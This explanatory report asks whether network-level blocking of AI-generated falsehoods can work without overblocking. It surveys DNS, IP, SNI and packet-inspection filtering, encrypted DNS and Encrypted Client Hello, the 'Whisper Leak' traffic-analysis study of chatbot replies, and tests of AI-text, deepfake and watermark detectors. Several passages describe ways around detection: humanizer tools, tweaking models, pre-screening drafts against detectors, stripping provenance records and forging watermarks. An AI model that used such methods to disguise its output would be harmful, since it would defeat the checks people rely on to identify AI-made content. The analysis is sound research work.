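# Can network-level filtering of AI-generated falsehoods work without mass overblocking?

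## What would the filter have to do, and what can a network see?

Network-level filtering is blocking by internet providers or state equipment on the path between a reader and a website, without involving the website, the platform or the reader's device. Many governments use it, mostly against child abuse images, unlicensed gambling and pirated films, and some use it against political opponents. Now that AI systems produce convincing text, images, audio and video very cheaply, a few people have suggested using it against AI-generated falsehoods. These are materials that an AI system made and that present something untrue as fact. The term excludes accurate AI-written summaries and lies typed by a person.

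No country appears to run a network-level filter specifically for AI-generated falsehoods, so the evidence on whether one could work comes from existing blocking systems and from the record of software that tries to recognise such material.

The filter would have to judge whether an AI system made each item, whether the item is false, and whether the provider can block it without blocking anything else. The first two judgments depend on the content, and software makes mistakes on both. The third depends on how the internet carries data, so even a flawless detector of AI-generated falsehoods would not settle it.

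### Who has raised the idea

The closest thing to a public proposal is Hinnerk Frech's *Thought Experiment* (DataEthics.eu, 2025). Frech argued that Europe has no defence against a coming wave of realistic fakes and asked readers to imagine a fence around a "European Internet", on the Chinese model. The fence would apply to companies and would not inspect individual items. To stay in the European market, OpenAI would have to make it impossible to generate fake videos of real people, and Meta would have to ban anti-democratic content. Frech then called the idea "inherently flawed", because EU members would never agree on what to ban and an authoritarian government could inherit the machinery. Frech preferred a proposal from the privacy activist Max Schrems and others to make platforms answer for their content as newspapers do.

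In Pakistan, the idea came from people defending a real project. In July 2024 Danyal Chaudhary, a lawmaker from the ruling party, said on television that the government's planned "firewall" was a filter for social media that people use against state institutions or for "propaganda against the country". A few days later Muhammad Azam Mughal, a board member of the country's software trade association, spoke of filtering out disinformation and information "against the state". Both men claimed that Western countries have such systems, but digital-rights specialists told Geo Fact Check that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom runs a national firewall (*Fact-check*, 2024). Chaudhary described a filter for hostile speech and mentioned neither AI nor falsity.

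*DNS at Risk* (2025), a report from i2Coalition, an industry group for internet infrastructure companies, lists limiting "so-called disinformation" among the aims that governments and private actors already pursue with network blocks.

France has gone furthest in defining "false". A bill of 21 July 2026 would let a judge order the urgent removal of false information that harms fundamental national interests. In its impact assessment, *Étude d'impact* (2026), the government points to the growing use of AI-made content and to a video circulating in December 2025 that announced a coup in France. Under a test from the Constitutional Council, France's constitutional court, the falsity must be objectively demonstrable, and opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations do not count. The judge assesses each case on its facts. The bill covers only content that is spread deliberately,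 on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means.

So the French drafters ask how a falsehood spreads rather than whether AI made it, and they leave a court to decide whether it is false. They also worry about speed, because the government notes that ordinary urgent proceedings can take several weeks while the content keeps circulating. A filter inside the network would have to apply something like the Council's test to every passing item in a fraction of a second.

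### Where the judging could happen

*A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) divides state blocking into three parts: prescription (deciding what kinds of material to block), identification (picking out the traffic that carries it) and interference (cutting or impairing that traffic). The survey came out of the Internet Research Task Force, a research body that works alongside the group that writes the internet's technical standards.

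This leaves two possible designs for filtering AI-generated falsehoods. Staff or software could crawl the web, judge what they find, and send providers a blocklist of forbidden domains or addresses. Or equipment on the network could read and judge each item as it passes. A blocklist can be no more precise than the labels a provider can see without reading the content, while live inspection requires that the provider be able to read it.

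Both designs can overblock, which means blocking material the filter was not meant to block, and underblock, which means missing material it was meant to block. In *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement*, Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues (2025) list both among the ongoing drawbacks of censorship, along with equipment costs and the loss of public trust. They trace both to imperfect rules and to lists that are incomplete or out of date. Better rules and lists would reduce these errors, but they would not prevent the overblocking that occurs when a label on the list covers more than the item somebody judged.

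### One page load, step by step

Suppose a reader taps a link to a post on a large platform, at https://platform.example/posts/812. Four things happen, and the reader's internet provider learns something different from each.

To reach platform.example, the browser needs the IP address of the website's server, which it looks up through the Domain Name System, or DNS. It sends a query to a recursive resolver, a server that does these lookups for many users and that the reader's own provider often runs. The query contains only the domain. Gahnberg (2026), in *Mandated DNS Blocking*, an Internet Society guide for lawyers, stresses that the rest of the address, here "/posts/812", plays no role until the browser has reached the website's server. From this query, the provider knows which customer wants which domain.

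Next the browser connects to the IP address it received. Every packet carries its source and destination addresses unencrypted, because routers need them to deliver it. The provider can therefore see which machine the customer is contacting, but this doesn't always identify the website. Hosting companies put many sites on one address. A content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare that serves unrelated websites from its own machines close to readers, may put thousands on one. A large service may also answer from hundreds or thousands of addresses.

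Then the browser and the server set up TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. The browser's first message, the ClientHello, usually names the site it wants in an unencrypted field called the Server Name Indication (SNI), so that a server hosting several sites knows which site's certificate to present. The provider can therefore usually see the domain even if it never saw the DNS query. Older versions of TLS also send the server's certificate, which contains the domain, unencrypted, but version 1.3 encrypts it.

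The browser sends the request for "/posts/812" only after this, and the server then sends back the text, picture or video. Both the request and the reply are encrypted, so the provider can count and time the packets but cannot read the post or tell which post it is.

On the older, unencrypted web it could have done both. Under plain HTTP, the page's name and contents cross the network as readable text, and Hall and colleagues describe the equipment for filtering on the page request as cheap and easy to install. Researchers found filters of this kind in a dozen countries, including China, India, Russia and Turkey. Little browsing still uses plain HTTP. Google has reported that 95% to 99% of page loads in Chrome use HTTPS, a share that has barely changed since about 2020.

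### What each blocking method can single out

False DNS answers are the most familiar blocking method in Europe. A court or ministry sends providers a list of domains, and the providers' resolvers stop returning the true addresses. *SAC127*, Greg Aaron's 2026 presentation for the security committee of ICANN, which coordinates domain names, describes three variants: the resolver can deny that the domain exists, return the address of another machine (perhaps one with a notice about the block), or not reply. In China, equipment on the line also inspects passing queries and injects forged replies, so changing resolver is not enough by itself to avoid the block.

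The smallest thing a false DNS answer can block is one name. A provider can block blog.example.org and leave the rest of example.org alone. If it blocks example.org, it also blocks every page on the site, every name beneath it, and email and any other service that depends on the same lookup. Domain Name Wire's *Report urges caution on governments' use of DNS blocking* (2025) describes a case in which the US government took down an entire website, with thousands of subdomains used by individuals and businesses, over the content of one subdomain. A takedown is a stronger step than a provider's false answer, but both act on whole domain names. Mistakes can block far more. In January 2014 a misconfiguration in China sent all the DNS requests passing through its national filter to a single domain, and Hall and colleagues report that people think this was the largest outage in the internet's history.

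Blocking by IP address acts one step later. Routers discard packets bound for a listed address, so the connection never forms (Internet Society, *Rebuilding Trust*, 2025). Readers can't get around this by changing resolver and have to relay their traffic through another machine, which is why Hall and colleagues call the method extremely effective. They also call it crude. The smallest unit it can block is one address, which may belong to a private server or be shared by thousands of unrelated sites. Austria's telecom regulator reversed a decision on IP blocking after it caused widespread harm to unrelated sites. Large services are also hard to block this way, since they may spread their content over thousands of addresses, while router tables hold a few thousand blocked addresses at most.

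SNI filtering avoids the problem of shared addresses. Equipment on the network reads the hostname in the ClientHello and cuts the connection if the name is on the list, so it can block bad.foo.example and allow good.foo.example even when both are on the same machine. Hall and colleagues name China, Egypt, Iran, Qatar, South Korea, Turkey, Turkmenistan and the United Arab Emirates as governments that do this widely. As with DNS filtering, the smallest unit it can block is a hostname, and blocking it blocks everything the host serves. A careless rule can match names too broadly and accidentally block a popular domain. Some systems also keep interfering after a match. For years, China's has disrupted later connections between the same reader and the same server address and port, even harmless ones, and on a shared address those may be connections to a different website.

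SNI filtering is one narrow use of deep packet inspection, in which equipment reassembles the stream of packets and examines the data inside. On an unencrypted page, the equipment can find a page name or a phrase in the text and cut that one connection, which makes this the most precise of the methods that don't break encryption. That precision depends on the search term. A keyword filter blocks every page containing the keyword, including articles that debunk a rumour, because they repeat its words. Hall and colleagues warn that such filters cause major overblocking.

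Timing is also a problem. To avoid slowing traffic, inspection equipment normally works on a copy while the original packets travel on. When it finds something to block, it injects forged "reset" packets that make one end or the other close the connection, but part of the content may already have arrived. A keyword match needs a few bytes, but a program judging whether a video shows an event that never happened would need much more of the video, and the reader would be watching meanwhile. Wendzel and colleagues describe how state systems save effort by checking most traffic quickly and superficially and reserving more intensive analysis for the few flows that look interesting. This helps only if the quick check has enough information to pick out the right flows, and over HTTPS it has just the site's name, some traits of the reader's software, and the size and timing of packets.

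Slowing traffic relies on the same identifiers as blocking it, so it can't target anything smaller. The provider lets the connection through but makes it so slow that the reader gives up. Wendzel and colleagues give the example of slowing the live stream of a protest. If the equipment can recognise only a protocol, it slows everything that uses that protocol. Iran, for example, has slowed HTTPS as a whole to push people back to unencrypted HTTP, which its filters could read.

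A provider can see an individual post by intercepting TLS, which involves placing its own equipment in the middle of the connection and presenting a substitute certificate in the website's name. The browser sets up encryption with the interceptor, which sets up a separate encrypted connection with the website and can read everything sent between them, including "/posts/812" and the text of the post. Browsers accept a certificate only if an authority on their trusted list has signed it, and otherwise show the reader a warning. The interceptor therefore needs either a trusted authority that will issue false certificates, which Hall and colleagues note that a state can compel, or some way of adding its own authority to the trusted list on every device.

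If that works, the filter can in principle remove one post and leave its neighbours alone. But a provider cannot tell which connection to a platform carries post 812 without decrypting it, so it has to decrypt them all. That exposes everything else they carry, including private messages and passwords. Apps that accept only their own maker's certificate would stop working. Messages with end-to-end encryption would stay unreadable because they are encrypted separately inside TLS.

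The coarsest method is a shutdown, in which the state withdraws the routes that connect a region to the rest of the internet. The smallest unit it can block is a whole region. Myanmar's junta did this in 2007, China did it in Xinjiang in 2009, and Egypt and Libya did it in 2011. A shutdown makes little sense as a response to a fake video, but governments have used it during unrest, when they fear rumours most. Wendzel and colleagues cite a 2023 study that still found total shutdowns in several countries.

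### One false post on a large platform

In the best case for the filter, a court has found the post at platform.example/posts/812 false by the strictest test, and a laboratory has proved that an AI system made it. Two of the three judgments are then complete and correct, and the provider has to stop the post from reaching its customers.

The DNS query and the SNI both contain "platform.example", and the IP address belongs to the platform or its CDN. The post number, 812, appears only inside the encrypted traffic. If somebody publishes a correction as post 813, the provider sees the same domain and address whether a reader opens the correction or the falsehood, so it can only block both or allow both. If the platform holds a million posts and 812 is the only target, blocking the domain has a precision (the share of blocked items that are targets) of one in a million, even if post 812 was correctly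 identified as false.

GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code in separate repositories. Hall and colleagues report that China dropped all traffic to GitHub for three days because a single repository contained undesirable content.

The state can therefore target a single post only by breaking the encryption, on the terms just described, or by enlisting the platform. The platform can read every post unencrypted, knows its number, and can delete it or hide it from readers in one country. Platforms can also keep databases of fingerprints (hashes) of known images and videos and compare uploads against them, allowing for some differences. This catches copies of a fake that someone has already identified. Hall and colleagues observe that working through platforms lets a government see encrypted traffic but uses up political capital with the companies. They also warn that lists of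 forbidden terms or users may be too broad or may take effect without proper legal process.

Frech's thought experiment and the French bill both end up relying on moderation by the platform, in which the network takes no part. In Frech's version, the network serves only as a threat that a platform will lose its European audience if it refuses the request. But carrying out that threat means blocking the whole platform, so it is credible only from a state prepared to overblock on the largest scale.

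Filtering is different when a falsehood has its own domain. A propaganda operation may run its own news site, or a copy of a real newspaper under a lookalike name. A DNS or SNI block on that domain affects little besides the operation, and the site can be judged in advance, without time pressure. But the block covers everything the site publishes, including anything accurate or written by a person, so the filter's target becomes closer to "untrustworthy publisher" than "AI-generated falsehood".

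### Hiding the domain as well

Providers can currently see enough to block a whole domain, but they are starting to see less. DNS queries used to cross the network as plain text. Newer protocols, such as DNS over HTTPS and DNS over TLS, encrypt the queries and send them to whichever resolver the reader's device or browser has chosen. The provider can then see that its customer is contacting a resolver, but not which domains the customer is looking up. DNS over HTTPS queries also mix with ordinary web traffic, which makes them harder to separate and block.

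Much therefore depends on who runs the resolver. Aaron estimates that about 21% of users worldwide rely on public resolvers, such as those of Google, Cloudflare and Quad9. That share roughly indicates how many people a provider's own false DNS answers would miss, but not how many encrypt their queries, since many queries to public resolvers are unencrypted.

The SNI field has been the most dependable source of names for a filter, but a way to hide it became an internet standard in March 2026. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme. A service provider such as a CDN publishes an encryption key, normally through DNS. The browser uses this key to encrypt an opening message that names the site it wants, then places the result inside an outer message with harmless values. An observer can read only the outer values. Connections to any of the sites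 behind the same provider are meant to look alike, and Rescorla and colleagues call such a group of sites an anonymity set.

They also acknowledge that an observer still learns which service provider the reader is contacting and sees the IP address. If the DNS query was unencrypted, the observer sees the domain too. So the gain is large for a small site behind a big CDN but slight for a platform that runs on its own addresses, because the IP address identifies the platform.

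Encrypted DNS and encrypted SNI together make the smallest unit a filter can block larger again. Where both are in use, a provider can no longer pick out one site on a CDN by name, and the visible label that remains is an address that the site may share with thousands of others. Some states have responded by blocking connections that hide the site's name. An earlier version of the scheme encrypted only the SNI field, and in 2020 China began to cut every connection that used it, whatever the destination. Researchers have also seen Russian filters block connections that leave the SNI out. Hall and colleagues note that such a rule guarantees overblocking, but that a censor may accept this while few people use the technique. The overblocking grows as more browsers and websites adopt it. In 2023 they described the new standard, then still a draft, as not yet widely deployed.

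### What packet sizes and timing still reveal

Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size or arrival time. Observers have long been able to use these patterns to guess which website someone is visiting, even through a VPN (a service that sends all of a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another network). In the most relevant recent experiment, *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone who could only watch the encrypted traffic could tell what a user was asking a chatbot about.

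It is easier to infer the content of encrypted traffic from chatbots than from most other services. Chatbots generate an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many send each token to the user as it appears. TLS adds a fixed number of bytes to whatever it encrypts, so an observer can work out the length of each token from the size of its packet. The observer can also measure the pauses between tokens.

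The two researchers, both at Microsoft, chose one sensitive question, whether money laundering is legal, and had a language model phrase it 100 ways. They sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, shuffled among 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They trained three kinds of classifier to separate the money-laundering replies from the rest using only sizes and timings, and held back a fifth of the phrasings for testing.

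They scored the classifiers on a scale where 100% means that every target ranks above every other item. The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models, according to their table of results (their text gives 17). Most of the classifiers' accuracy came from sizes. Models that send tokens in large batches leaked less, with scores between 82% and 84% for the three Google Gemini models. However, Amazon's two models batch very little and had the lowest scores of the named providers, at 71% and 78%.

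McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target, an observer could flag between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. At a 50% detection rate, precision would fall to about 10% or far lower for nine of those models.

The projection is less certain than it looks, and the researchers themselves urge a conservative reading. "No false alarms" means that the classifier flagged none of the background questions in the test, of which there were at most 11,716. That result is compatible with a true false positive rate of about one in 4,000. With 10,000 background conversations for every target conversation, that rate would produce two to three false alarms per target. Because the classifier would also miss most of the targets, precision could be below 10%. However, a state could collect far more training data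 than two researchers did, and accuracy was still rising with more data when they stopped.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since begun adding random padding to each piece of a streamed answer. In a test on one model, padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and McDonald and Bar Or judge that this probably removes the practical risk from current methods. Sending tokens in groups of five or injecting dummy packets lowered scores by similar amounts, but the dummy packets doubled or tripled the traffic.

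If a government used the technique anyway and it worked perfectly, the provider would know that a customer had discussed a certain subject with a chatbot. The provider could already tell from the domain that an AI system was writing the answers, so authorship is easy to establish for this kind of traffic. It would not be as easy for the falsehoods that spread, because once someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a post, readers download it with the rest of the page and the timing of the tokens is lost.

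The pattern also wouldn't show whether a reply is true. The classifier learns what replies on one subject tend to look like from outside, and true and false replies on the same subject can look identical. If a chatbot tells a voter "the polls close at seven" when they close at eight, the encrypted packets are the same size as those for the correct answer, because "seven" and "eight" both have five letters.

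## How well can software tell that content is AI-made and false?

Even if a network filter could read all the traffic, it would have to judge separately whether content is AI-made and whether it is false. Plenty of accurate writing now comes partly from AI, as the title of *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) indicates. People also mislead each other without AI. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study of political fakes from social media, points to "cheapfakes", which need only cropping, splicing or Photoshop, and to real photographs with deceptive captions.

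A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, and its detection rate is the share of targets it correctly flags. Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an item counts as AI-made. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so neither means much without the other. Accuracy, which vendors like to advertise, can be very misleading. *VendorBench-100* (2026), by Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, tested 36 image detectors on 100 difficult images, 79 of which were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have been 79% accurate.

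### Recognising AI-written text

Some text detectors measure how predictable the writing is. A language model estimates how likely each word was, given the words before it. If the typical word had a one-in-five chance, the passage has a "perplexity" of 5. Chatbots favour likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. It also tends to be evenly predictable, whereas people mix routine phrases with surprising ones, a variation that detector makers call burstiness. Formulaic human prose is predictable too, so these detectors can mistake it for AI text.

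Other detectors are classifiers, programs that learn the difference from many labelled examples of human and AI writing. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in mid-2026, GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while Pangram and Originality.ai use classifiers. Pangram's makers also search for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and retrain it on them.

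Commercial AI-text detectors do very well on text that is wholly human or wholly AI-written. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago study, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage. With the threshold at the middle of the scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.11% and GPTZero 0.71%. A free detector built on an older model flagged 95% of the human passages.

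Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages at that threshold, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, although it missed far fewer when Jabarian and Imas tuned its threshold for each kind of text. They tuned on the same passages they scored, which inflates every detector's results. Finding no false alarms in 1,992 passages is also compatible with an actual false positive rate of about one in 660.

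Short texts are harder for detectors to classify. On restaurant reviews of under 50 words, about the length of many social media posts, the false positive rate reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. GPTZero also missed a fifth of the short reviews written by one AI model. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short passages.

Epoch AI tested detectors on newer models and got similar results for plain prompts. Its human-written sample was 495 passages of about 500 words from 99 authors, all published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When Epoch AI asked three recent models for a piece on a given topic, each detector caught at least 99% of the results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the two leading detectors also made no errors on 200 human texts and a set of unedited passages from recent models.

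### Edited and disguised text

Much real writing is partly human and partly AI-made. A person drafts an article and a chatbot tidies the grammar, or a chatbot drafts it and a person corrects the facts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a test on abstracts of research papers from 2013 to 2015, when no chatbot could have helped. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals. After an AI system lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%.

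Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the filter's rule. The software had edited the text, but a person had written it and decided what it said. A filter that treats every trace of AI as AI authorship would flag many people who use a grammar tool, and probably a larger share of those who write in a second language.

Detectors also appear to perform worse outside English. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles as AI-generated, and its performance fell by 69% on human articles that GPT-4o had polished.

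Some detectors offer a "mixed" verdict for such cases, but acting on it wrongly flags more human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Counting GPTZero's "mixed" and less confident verdicts as AI use raised its false positive rate about tenfold from a very low level.

Good detectors also disagree with each other on real publications. The newspaper researchers ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written and half human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram had labelled the article AI-written and GPTZero had not.

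Deliberately disguising AI-written text mostly lowers the detection rate. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of these pieces, and 24% to 29% when the author was a scientist.

Tests disagree on how well detectors catch AI text that has been rewritten by "humanizers", tools designed to escape detection. Jabarian and Imas used one called StealthGPT and found that Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. In the study of abstracts a year later, fewer than 4% of AI rewrites remained detectable after humanizing. The texts differed, and both detectors and humanizers change within a year, so neither result can be assumed to last.

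Changing the language model itself can also defeat detectors. FICS Research (2026), a University of Florida institute, reported that a simple tweak left commercial detectors unable to tell a model's output from human text. A propaganda operation could also run its drafts through the same commercial detectors the filter uses and publish only those that passed. The near-perfect scores above come from writers who weren't trying to evade detection, so they are weak evidence of how well detectors would catch the people the filter targets.

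### Images, audio and video from real circulation

Image and video detectors look for traces that generators leave. Many generators build a small internal version of a picture and enlarge it, which leaves faint regular patterns in the fine detail. Video detectors also look for unnatural changes from frame to frame. These methods can score close to 100% on collections that researchers generate in the laboratory.

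Detectors do much worse on fakes that people have actually shared. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) assembled 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages, that social media users and journalists had flagged as possibly AI-manipulated during 2024. This material is probably harder to judge than average, because people tend to flag what puzzles them, but a filter for falsehoods would meet many such cases.

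The best commercial detectors were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The image detector caught 71% of fakes, and its precision of 99% implies that it wrongly flagged around 1% of real images. The video detector caught 77% of fakes and, judging by the mix of real and fake clips, wrongly flagged about a fifth of the real ones.

The audio result looks strongest, but the researchers sometimes labelled a clip as fake only if two commercial detectors agreed, which favours commercial detectors. Background music, which people often add to fake recordings, raised the miss rate of open-source audio models by 26%, even after the models were trained further on part of the collection.

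In September 2025 Lin and colleagues ran commercial tools on political images and videos from their database. The published accuracy and miss rates give only rough false positive rates, because only about 32 of the 232 images and 32 of the 173 videos were authentic.

Reality Defender, the most accurate tool on images, missed 5.5% of fakes and wrongly flagged about 4 of the 32 real images. On video, AI or Not missed 17% of fakes and wrongly flagged about 19 of the 32 real clips. Hive Moderation wrongly flagged only about 3 real clips but missed 66% of fakes. Lin and colleagues describe Hive's errors as real videos called fake, but their figures fit only fakes called real. Every commercial tool was less accurate on video than a program that called everything fake.

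In spring 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs of the war between the United States and Iran, the kind of material a government might most want checked quickly. The tools wrongly labeled photographs AI-generated in 10 of 75 checks (13.33%). One tool, ScamAI, was wrong about six of the 15 photographs. The sample was small and contained no fakes, so the test did not measure how often the tools catch them. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, a test of more than a dozen tools, recommends using them to support a suspicion and confirming any result by other means.

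Blocking requires a very low false positive rate, so the most useful tests fix that rate first. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested a detector sold by their own company, BitMind. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 96% of AI images from a panel of 21 generators, and 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. At its default threshold, it caught 58% of the fake videos but wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. A company has little reason to understate its own product's performance, so these figures are probably not too low.

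Open-source video detectors did even worse in November 2026. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 10,000 videos, including crime, disaster and war footage. At a 1% false positive rate, the best caught 14% of fakes, the next best caught 11%, and most caught little more than the 1% expected from random guessing. People did no better. More than 200 volunteers, including 13 AI specialists, watched 22 of the clips, recognised 45% of the fakes and called a third of the real clips AI-made.

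Compression explains a good part of the drop. Platforms re-encode uploaded videos to save space, discarding fine detail, where many of the traces are. This happens again each time a video moves to another platform. Liu and colleagues imitated the settings of six platforms, including WhatsApp, TikTok and X. Five re-encodings lowered one leading detector's score from 0.93 to about 0.5, the level of chance, on a set of videos it had handled well.

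Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found an even steeper fall in detection in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They took real footage of wars, disasters and emergencies and used nine generators to continue each clip from its first frame. Detectors built on language models caught 46.0% of these fakes on average, but 1.4% after simulated sharing on social media.

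Compression and cheap cameras can also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues included real videos with focus problems, grain and colour fringes because these flaws resemble the marks AI generators leave. Detectors also miss some partial edits. At its default threshold, BitMind missed about half the images in which AI had repainted only one area, although it caught every image from some generators that make the whole picture.

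Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfake detection at the University at Buffalo, told the Columbia Journalism Review that detectors become outdated if their training has not included the newest kinds of fake. Miyachi and Uys tested versions of their detector on videos from recent generators. The November 2025 version had an 86% chance of rating a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real clip. The April 2026 version, which had trained on output from those generators, had a 94% chance. Retraining therefore helps a good deal, but a national filter would have to repeat it indefinitely.

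### Marks that the maker adds

Software can identify AI-made content more reliably if the generator deliberately marks it. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding words to split its vocabulary in half before choosing each word, and slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check for it by counting the favoured words.

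In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be words the watermark favours, give or take 7, by chance alone. Ordinary text would reach a count of 140 less than once in ten million passages. The operator can calculate the false positive rate for any threshold and set it as low as it likes. But if somebody paraphrases watermarked text with a count of 140 so that half the words are back at chance, the expected count falls to 120, which ordinary text reaches about once in 400 passages. A filter with a threshold of 140 would miss the paraphrased text.

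Images, audio and video can also carry watermarks. Google's SynthID adds an imperceptible signal to the output of Google's generators. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026, according to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union site, though OpenAI's public checking tool covers only still images and audio.

A coalition of technology and media companies developed the C2PA standard for signed metadata. Under this standard, a camera or an AI tool attaches a record of how it made the file. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the content, and the tool signs it with a private cryptographic key. Software that opens the file recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails. But anyone can delete the record, take a screenshot or upload the file to a service that strips metadata, leaving an ordinary unlabelled image.

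A valid mark is strong evidence that AI made the content, but a missing mark is not evidence either way. Deshmukh and colleagues note that watermarks and signed records depend on makers choosing to take part. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the watermarking step, and even a law requiring companies to add marks would be hard to apply to that person.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* warns that a malicious person can also imitate a text watermark to make unmarked writing appear AI-generated. If a network blocked text because it carried a watermark, a forger could get a genuine document censored. The memo also cites the US standards agency NIST, which considers the effectiveness of synthetic text detection still in dispute.

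### Judging whether a claim is false

None of these techniques checks whether content is true. To do that, a program has to pick out the factual claim in an item, search for evidence, and compare the two. Language models can attempt all three steps, and the difficulty depends mostly on what evidence the search can find.

Old claims are the easiest to check. If fact-checkers have already examined a rumour that a vaccine contains microchips, the software mainly has to detect that a new post repeats it in other words.

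New claims are harder for software to judge. In the first hour after the French coup video appeared in December 2025, the program could have found no fact-check, only a lack of confirmation from other outlets. A genuine coup might begin with the same lack of confirmation. The program could treat unconfirmed reports as false and block the first true report of a real event, or it could wait for evidence while the video spreads.

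Contested and partly true claims often have no single correct verdict. For example, a politician may quote a real unemployment figure from an unrepresentative month. A program applying the French constitutional test would need to identify such claims and give no verdict on them. If it had to label every claim "true" or "false", it would get many of these wrong whichever label it chose.

The general-purpose AI models in Lin and colleagues' test come nearest to automated fact-checking, because several of the paid ones could search the web and compare an image with published reports. The test also counted crude edits made without AI as fake. GPT-5 caught 82% of the fake images and wrongly flagged almost none of the real ones. On video it caught 63% and wrongly flagged about 2 of 32. Newer models probably do better. But the test excluded items whose authenticity the researchers found too hard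 to determine, and a censor's errors would matter most on those items.

Human judgment limits how accurate a detector can be shown to be, because detectors are scored against labels that people assign. Chandra and colleagues had their lead reviewer recheck a tenth of the collection. Reviewers could search for original sources and could answer "unknown". The lead reviewer's verdict differed from the first one for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio clips and 9% of images. Changes between "real" and "fake" were rarer, at 2.1%, 0.6% and zero. Most of the disagreement was about whether the evidence was good enough to decide.

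These reviewers were judging whether a recording was authentic, a question that has a definite answer even when nobody can find it. Whether a political claim is false also depends on how one interprets the wording and which context one considers relevant. Fact-checkers probably disagree more often about political claims, so 7% to 9% is better treated as the low end of human disagreement.

### Satire, quotation and debunking

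A filter that has correctly identified a false claim still has to distinguish the items that assert it from those that only mention it. The false claim "the election has moved to Thursday" may appear in a fake announcement, a newspaper report about the fake, the election office's denial, a complaint to the police and a comedian's sketch. A program that matches the claim will flag all five, as a keyword filter would, and the denial may well be the closest match.

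Image matching also flags fact-checking pages, because they normally show the fake image next to an explanation. Testing for AI origin doesn't prevent this, since the image really is AI-made. The filter can therefore block an accurate page even when both detectors are right about the image.

The software has to judge whether a speaker is asserting a claim, reporting it or mocking it, which may depend on a caption, a tone of voice or the site's reputation. People find this difficult too. Lin and colleagues could not settle whether an authentic newscast that shows a deepfake should count as true or false. Their labelling instructions classed memes and cartoons as "fake", so a detector that reproduced their labels perfectly would have flagged political satire along with deception.

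### Combining the two judgments

If the filter blocks an item only when both tests flag it, an accurate item written by a person gets blocked only if both tests are wrong. An accurate AI-generated item has less protection because the origin test correctly flags it, so an error by the falsity test is enough to block it.

The table below combines the origin results above with assumed rates for detecting falsity, since no test described here measures falsity on ordinary traffic. The falsity test is assumed to wrongly flag 2% to 10% of accurate items and catch 60% to 90% of false ones. For now, the two tests are treated as independent so that their rates can be multiplied.

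| Material | Origin test: false positive rate | Origin test: detection rate | Accurate human items blocked | Accurate AI-made items blocked | AI-generated falsehoods blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of several hundred words | 0.1–1% | 82–99% | 0.002–0.1% | 2–10% | 49–89% |
| Images in circulation | 1–13% | 58–94% | 0.02–1.3% | 1–9% | 35–85% |
| Video, strict threshold | 1% | 14–24% | 0.02–0.1% | 0.3–2% | 8–22% |
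| Video, ordinary threshold | 14–21% | 58–77% | 0.3–2% | 1–8% | 35–69% |

The figures in the text row apply when writers only ask the AI for a particular style. If they use a good humanizer, the detection rate could fall below 4%. The image row covers both cautious and aggressive detectors, so its best false positive rate and best detection rate come from different products.

The fourth column is the most optimistic because it assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely in practice. Shaky, heavily compressed footage of a sudden event is the sort of clip that an origin detector mistakes for AI output and for which a fact-checking program finds no confirmation. The errors are even more closely linked if the program treats suspected AI origin as a reason to doubt the content.

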